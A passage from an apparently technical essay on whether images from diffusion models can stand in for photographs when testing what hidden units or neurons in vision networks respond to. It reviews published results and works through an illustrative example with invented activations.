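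coverage = (photographs with a generated image in their neighbourhood) / (all photographs)

Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of mugs, only one of them taken in a studio, and a generator produces 100 images of studio mugs. The generated images cluster around that one photograph, so density is high but coverage is only 1/10. Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage. SDXL instead had low density and low coverage, which suggests that its images had moved away from the photographs altogether. With short prompts, SDXL tends towards stylised, art-like pictures, so the words "realistic photo" are useful in the prompts for units.

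Detailed captions written from real photographs increased coverage and improved accuracy, especially for newer generators. Much of the problem therefore comes from the details that short prompts leave out. The problem is also not a fixed property of diffusion models. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the generator Imagen on ImageNet. A classifier trained only on the resulting images scored 69.2% on photographs, compared with 73.1% for one trained on photographs.

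The trace left by the autoencoder seems to explain little of the loss. Passing the training photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder lowered performance by only 2.5 points, while training on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered it by 27.5. The two effects may not be additive, but most of the difference must come from the content, the style or the denoiser.

### Why a training result says little about a fixed unit

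Training changes a network's weights, but testing a unit does not. Images can therefore be poor training data even if existing units respond to them as they do to natural photographs. For example, if a training set contained 500 copies of one good photograph for each class, a classifier trained on it would do badly on other photographs because it would have seen only one example of each class. Any existing unit would still respond to each copy exactly as it does to the original, because the images are identical.

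Training a classifier on generated images can give poor results even if units respond normally to each image. The classifier has to learn what varies within a class, which depends on the whole collection, whereas a unit with fixed weights responds to each image independently of the others.

The opposite test, which runs a classifier trained on photographs on generated images, is closer to testing a fixed unit. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that such classifiers classified the generated images well, and that images from newer generators were increasingly easy to classify. This fits the high activations that Kopf and colleagues measured in class outputs, but it doesn't show how hidden units respond.

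### Realistic images in an unrepresentative collection

Generated images can look real individually but differ greatly from photographs as a collection. This is easier to see in the results of Marwood and colleagues, who ran both tests on the same sets of images. They measured variety as the average squared distance between an image and the centre of its class in CLIP's feature space.

| Images | Variety (× 10⁻⁵) | Trained on photographs, tested on these images | Trained on these images, tested on photographs |
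|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance 7.5 | 1.23 | 72.2% | 26.3% |
| Guidance 2.5 | 2.05 | 59.2% | 43.4% |
| Varied prompts | 2.49 | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% | 80.8% |

As the generated images became more varied, a classifier trained on photographs recognised them less reliably, but they became more useful as training data. Choosing a generator by how reliably a classifier recognises its images would therefore select the least varied set, which was the least like ImageNet in its variety.

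In CLIP's feature space, the average photograph had a similarity of 0.835 to the centre of the photographs in its class. Images generated with a guidance of 7.5 had almost the same similarity to that centre, 0.839, but a similarity of 0.969 to their own centre. The generated images were therefore about as close to the photographs' centre as ordinary photographs were, but they were packed together on one side of it. Checking the images one at a time would not reveal this clustering.

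Better generators don't necessarily reduce the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generators which followed prompts more accurately produced worse training sets when the prompt was only a class name.

A lack of variety in generated images matters for tests of units even if every unit responds to those images as it does to photographs. Fifty similar pictures of mugs show only how a unit responds to one kind of mug. If the unit detects only mugs seen from the side, and the generator always draws them from the side, the description "mug" will pass the test when it should fail.

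Low variety can also distort a test that uses a threshold. Suppose a unit's activations on photographed mugs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and its activations on generated mugs have the same average but a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, 31% of the photographs pass a threshold of 6, but only 16% of the generated images do. With a threshold of 4, the figures are 69% and 84%. The generated images look like weaker examples in the first test and stronger examples in the second, although their average activation matches the photographs'.

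## Checking synthetic findings against photographs

Researchers can fit the generator to a network's training photographs so that the generated images resemble them more closely. They can also repeat an experiment with photographs, or use a few photographs to correct its findings.

### Fitting prompts to ImageNet

A prompt with the word "plate" produces the kind of plate the generator associates with the word, which may not be the kind in ImageNet. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) replaced each class name with a new word fitted to ImageNet's photographs of that class. Their method, Textual Inversion, treats the new word as a vector in the generator's text encoder. It adjusts this vector over 3,000 steps to minimise the denoiser's usual training error on those photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the new word. This can correct content and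 style, but the generator's weights stay fixed, so its decoder still leaves traces in the images.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, measured the effect on Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Prompt | FID to ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 33.8 | 68% |
| Fitted word | 27.1 | 74% |

Fitting the word reduced the FID by about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance would exist between any two finite sets of photographs, so it isn't all due to generation. The rise in accuracy alone would be weak evidence of a closer match, because Marwood and colleagues found that less varied images are also easier to classify. The FID also improved, which makes a real improvement in content more likely.

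### Do the failures recur in photographs?

Vendrow and colleagues show how a synthetic test can give the wrong explanation. They prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the images right, which suggested that grass was the problem. When the prompt used the fitted word for "plate" instead, accuracy was 75% with grass and 90% without it.

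The plates themselves caused most of the difference. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion generated almost only empty ones. When Vendrow and colleagues used the fitted word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%.

They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and present the classifier's labels for these photographs as confirmation that emptiness caused the errors. This is a good design because it varies the two possible causes, emptiness and setting, separately. But the evidence consists of example photographs, so it supports the explanation without showing how often the classifier fails on real empty plates.

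Dünkel and colleagues compared generated and real images of bad weather. They trained small add-ons to the generator that increase snow, rain or fog by an adjustable amount. They also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that includes labelled weather conditions. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, with fog reducing it most. Even at the highest strength, 3.0, accuracy was higher than on the real bad-weather photographs.

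Bad weather lowered accuracy on both the generated images and the photographs, but by different amounts. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the OOD-CV photographs are harder for other reasons, such as image quality, size and noise. They may be right, but milder weather or clearer views in the generated images would produce the same gap. Comparing bad-weather photographs with fair-weather ones of similar quality would help separate these explanations.

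The choice of images to discard can also change the result. A generator asked for heavy snow may cover the object completely, and the classifier's failure to recognize it is then counted as an error. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a set of generated images by hand and tested two automatic filters on it. A filter based on CLIP's similarity between image and text caught 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but it also discarded 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which adds comparisons with the image before the weather change, caught 88% and discarded 12% of the good ones.

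The good images that the CLIP filter discarded were often the hard ones, so the classifier seemed more robust than it was. A filter could distort a test of a unit in the same way. If a researcher keeps only the images of mugs with the highest CLIP scores, the unit's average activation may rise because the atypical mugs are gone. Vendrow and colleagues set their CLIP cut-off for objects at a level that a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs of the class would fail. Applying the same cut-off to the photographs in the comparison would make the selection fairer.

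Photographs also need checking, because crowdworkers in the same paper found the requested setting less often in Bing search results than in the generated images. A search for "striped cushion" may return plain cushions, which would make a unit that responds to stripes seem less responsive to photographs than it is.

### Monkey neurons and their digital twins

*Letting the neural code speak* tests descriptions of neurons in two areas of the monkey visual cortex, V1 (an early stage of visual processing) and V4 (a middle stage). The test relies on a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response to an image.

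The language model Gemini turned each description into 15 prompts, and Imagen 4 generated the images. A program then tried versions of each image that were rotated by any angle, shifted slightly, and resized by up to 10%, and kept the one with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, the program did the same with random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons whose predicted response passed each percentile of the responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

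| Area | Threshold | Generated from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The rows for low responses use separate descriptions of what suppresses a neuron.

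The twin predicted every response used in this table. The researchers trained and tested it on recordings of neurons from monkeys looking at natural images. They kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses correlated above 0.4, which was 84% of those in V1 and 52% in V4. The monkeys never saw the generated images. The paper acknowledges this limitation and cites earlier work that tested similar twins against live recordings.

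The V4 twin computes a weighted sum of features from a frozen ResNet-50, so the study partly tests an artificial network. If the ResNet-50 responds unusually to generated images, the twin's prediction will change even if the response of the monkey's neuron would not.

The random photographs show that rotating and resizing an arbitrary picture is rarely enough to produce an extreme response. They can't reveal a general boost for Imagen 4's pictures, because that would raise only the values in the column for generated images. A better control would test each neuron on pictures generated for the other neurons. The researchers already have those pictures, so this would take little extra work.

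The suppressive descriptions partly fill this gap. Imagen 4 generated both sets of images, and in V4 one set drove predicted responses to the top of the range and the other to the bottom. A constant boost or drop in responses to generated images couldn't produce both effects. The evidence is weaker in V1, where only 56.6% of neurons reached the bottom 5%.

The two columns may also summarise the images differently. The paper describes the results for generated images as those of each neuron's best image. A random photograph has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would pass for

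1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

of neurons, even without rotation or resizing. The reported 8.8% therefore can't be the result for the best of 15 random photographs. The 99th percentile is a safer comparison. The best of 15 unaltered photographs would pass it for only about 14% of neurons, still far below 84.4%.

### Concept directions from generated and real images

Some researchers study directions in a layer's feature space instead of single units. A concept activation vector is a direction from the features of random images towards those of images that show a concept. One simple version subtracts the two averages:

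v = (mean features of concept images) − (mean features of random images)

If generated and real images of stripes give nearly the same direction, the cosine similarity between the two directions will be close to 1. Even the directions from two sets of real images won't have a similarity of exactly 1, so the comparison needs a reference.

*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, Borrego and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of similarities for several concepts. For each one, it compares the similarity between two sets of real images with the similarity between generated and real images.

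| Concept | Real and real | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and real | SDXL and real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Newspaper | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Taxi sign | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The generated honeycombs are fairly close to the reference, but the taxi signs aren't. Campi and colleagues conclude that generated images work best for simple concepts such as textures, but "striped" was an exception, with a similarity of 0.48 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.62 for SDXL.

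They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real images of each concept. The similarity for "striped" rose from 0.48 to 0.92. Fine-tuning normally leaves the decoder unchanged, so the traces it leaves in images can't explain most of the original gap. The generator had probably been drawing the wrong sort of stripes. Part of this gain may be inflated if the images used for fine-tuning also helped to define the real direction. Fine-tuning barely raised the similarity for taxi signs (0.53 to 0.58) and lowered it for steeples (0.85 to 0.75).

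In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer generators, 41 concepts and four ImageNet classifiers. The average similarity was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so newer generators evidently don't always produce a closer match.

They also compared the images in CLIP's feature space. Generated and real images of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.74 among real images. So where the CLIP similarities that Kopf and colleagues used to choose a generator and prompt fall below 1, much of the gap is probably ordinary variation between photographs. The generated images were again more similar to each other than the real ones were, at 0.86 to 0.91.

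A synthetic shift could produce the low agreement between directions even if the generator drew every concept well. Suppose that the random images are photographs, that c is the direction found with real concept images, and that generation adds a shift s. The direction found with generated images is then c + s. If s is at right angles to c,

cosine similarity = |c| / √(|c|² + |s|²)

A similarity of 0.54 would require s to be about 1.6 times as long as c. Using generated images for the random set as well would cancel s. If the similarity still stayed low, then either the generated images depict the concept differently from photographs or the network responds to it differently.

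The choice of images also affects conclusions about what a classifier uses. Astolfi and colleagues scored how much each concept contributes to a class. "Spotted" contributed 0.171 to "dalmatian" when the concept's direction came from real images, but only 0.018 to 0.032 when it came from generated ones. For "honeycombed" and "honeycomb", real images gave a score of 0.193, and images from the three generators gave 0.110 to 0.193.

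They then used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept out of photographs of the class. On average, the score fell by 0.031 with directions from real images and by 0.013 to 0.016 with directions from generated ones. They take this as a sign that the generated concepts don't fully match the real ones. But the edited photographs are partly synthetic. If a direction from generated images also captures how those images differ from photographs, the edit removes the concept but adds some of that difference, so the score would fall less. Running the photographs through the same editor without removing anything would test this.

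A high classification score wouldn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to find horses, then built a second one from the images that the first had wrongly labelled as horses. The two had similar accuracy on the same test images. A direction can therefore separate striped images from others by using a feature that accompanies stripes rather than the stripes themselves, whether the images are generated or real.

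### Using a few photographs to align scores

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of real images and many generated ones to produce a list of possible labels for a new image. The list is meant to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the method still gives a guarantee for new real images.

Each label gets a score that is higher when the label fits the image worse, and the list includes every label whose score is no higher than a threshold. To set the threshold, a researcher can look at the scores of the correct labels for 15 photographs. For a new photograph from the same source, the correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 16, so it is the highest with probability 1/16. If the threshold is the highest of the first 15 scores, the list therefore includes the correct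 label with probability 15/16, or 93.75%. This is just short of 95%, so to guarantee 95% the standard method has to list every label, which is useless.

Bashari and colleagues add 1,000 generated images and align the two sets of scores by rank:

1. They work out where a real score of each rank would probably fall among the generated scores if both had the same distribution. This gives a range of generated scores for each rank.
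2. They map each real score to the nearest generated score at or below it within that range. If the real score lies outside the range, they move it to the closer end.
3. They apply the 95% threshold from the generated scores to the mapped score.

With 15 photographs, 1,000 generated images and the range width they used, the formulas reduce to a simple rule:

threshold = the larger of (highest photograph score) and (952nd-lowest generated score)

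Because the threshold is never below the highest photograph score, the list contains the correct label at least 93.75% of the time, no matter how unrealistic the generated images are. Realistic images bring that rate closer to 95% without the list having to include every label.

The guarantee requires the 15 photographs to come from the same source as the new ones, so studio photographs of mugs can't support a guarantee about mugs on cluttered desks. The generated scores must also be continuous, so that ties don't occur. Many hidden units output exactly zero for many images, but Bashari and colleagues point out that adding a tiny random amount to tied scores solves this.

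The method was tested on 30 ImageNet classes with CLIP as the classifier. Using generated images alone missed the 95% target for some classes because scores on generated images did not match scores on real ones. The combined method stayed within its theoretical limits even for Siberian huskies, where the generated images looked very different from the photographs.

A researcher could use the same rule to find an activation that most photographs of mugs will exceed. Here high activations mean a good fit, so the order reverses, and the limit is the smaller of two values: the lowest activation among 15 mug photographs and the 49th-lowest among 1,000 generated mugs. If these are 2.1 and 3.0, the limit is 2.1. The generated images alone would have given 3.0, with no guarantee that most photographs would exceed it.

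### A full test for a striped-texture unit

Suppose a researcher suspects that a hidden unit responds to striped texture. A full test would use these images, each in a striped and a plain version:

- photographs of shirts, cushions and awnings;
- a second, separate set of similar photographs;
- the first photographs after a pass through the first generator's autoencoder;
- images of the same subjects from that generator;
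- images from a second generator with a different autoencoder, or none.

All files should have the same size and compression before the network receives them. Prompts for the plain images should contain "a plain shirt", because generators often ignore instructions such as "without stripes".

The table gives invented average activations for two units, D and E. The contrast is the striped average minus the plain one.

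| Images | Unit D: plain | Unit D: striped | Unit D: contrast | Unit E: plain | Unit E: striped | Unit E: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photographs | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second photographs | 1.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| First photographs after the autoencoder | 1.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| First generator | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
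| Second generator | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

A researcher who used only the first generator couldn't tell Units D and E apart, because both average 2.0 on its plain images and 6.0 on its striped ones. On photographs, stripes raise Unit D's average by 4.0 but Unit E's by only 2.0.

The difference is easier to see if we write the average activation as a sum:

activation = m + b·(stripes) + g·(generated) + k·(stripes and generated)

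Each bracket is 1 if the images have that property and 0 if they don't. The term m is the average response to photographs without stripes, b is the effect of stripes in photographs, and g is a constant offset for all generated images. The interaction k is the extra response when an image is both striped and generated.

Subtracting the plain generated average from the striped one gives

(m + b + g + k) − (m + g) = b + k

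The offset g disappears, but the interaction k stays. For Unit D, g is 1.0 and k is 0, so subtracting the plain images gives the right answer of 4.0. For Unit E, g is also 1.0, but k is 2.0, so the same subtraction gives 4.0 instead of 2.0. More plain generated images would not help. Finding k requires photographs with and without stripes:

k = (contrast on generated images) − (contrast on photographs)

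An interaction like this is plausible. A unit might respond to thin, sharp edges, and a decoder might sharpen the edges of stripes. Plain cloth has few edges to sharpen, so the effect would barely show in the plain images.

The autoencoder copies show the same shirts and cushions as the first photographs, but Unit E's contrast rises from 2.0 to 3.0. If the effects are additive, the autoencoder accounts for about half of the interaction. The other half could come from the denoiser, guidance, or bolder stripes in the generated images than in the photographs. If photographs of equally bold stripes also raised the contrast to 3.0, that second half would be an ordinary effect of content.

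The second generator gives a contrast of 3.2 for Unit E instead of 4.0, which suggests that the result depends on how the images were made. The two generators give matching contrasts for Unit D, but this doesn't rule out an interaction, because both might sharpen stripes by the same amount.

Between the two sets of photographs, the contrast changes by 0.2 for each unit, so Unit E's interaction of 2.0 is far larger than the variation between collections of real images. Without the second set, a researcher could mistake any difference between two collections for an effect of generation. The study by Sen Sarma and colleagues has this problem because it lacks such a control.

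Measuring an interaction takes more images than measuring a contrast. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 and each group has n independent images, the standard error of k is

2 · √(4/n) = 4/√n

With 50 images per group, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.57, so an interaction of 2.0 would be easy to detect but one of 0.5 would not. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 would take 800 images per group. For a rare texture, a researcher might have only 15 striped and 15 plain photographs. With 50 generated images of each kind, the standard error would then be about 0.83, and the comparison could still flag an interaction as large as 2.0.

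### Which claims survive

Suppose the researcher also tries the description "wood grain" for comparison. Both units average 4.0 on photographs of wood grain and 5.0 on the first generator's images of it, so wood grain has the constant offset but no interaction. The table shows checks of three claims that the generated images appear to support for both units.

| Claim | First generator, both units | Unit D on photographs | Unit E on photographs |
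|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes excite the unit more than wood grain does | 6.0 against 5.0 | 5.0 against 4.0: true | 3.0 against 4.0: false |
| Stripes raise the activation by 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0: true | 2.0: too high |
| The average for striped images is above 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0: false | 3.0: false |

A constant offset does not change the ranking of descriptions, but an interaction can reverse it, as in Unit E, where the generated images favour the wrong description. The ranking is reliable when the gap between two descriptions is larger than any plausible difference between their interactions. An interaction could easily erase a gap of 0.3 between "striped" and "ribbed", but a gap of 5.0 between "striped" and "plain wall" would be hard to reverse.

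A constant offset also leaves a contrast unchanged, but an interaction changes the contrast's size. Stripes raise Unit E's activation in photographs, so the claim is right about the direction of the effect but not its size. The direction would also be wrong if k were larger than the contrast on generated images. Researchers who need only the direction can therefore tolerate a much larger interaction than those who want to know how strongly a unit responds.

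Even a constant offset between generated images and photographs prevents findings about absolute activation from transferring. Unit D responds to stripes in the same way in both kinds of image, yet its average activation on striped images exceeds 5.5 only when they are generated. The same offset inflates an AUC that compares generated images with photographic controls. Subtracting g, measured on plain images, would correct Unit D's figure to 5.0, but it would also give 5.0 for Unit E, whose true figure is 3.0. Absolute activation on striped photographs therefore has to be measured on striped photographs.

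None of these measurements shows how the unit detects stripes. Even for Unit D, a researcher would need to compare the paths through earlier layers before using generated images to explain the mechanism.
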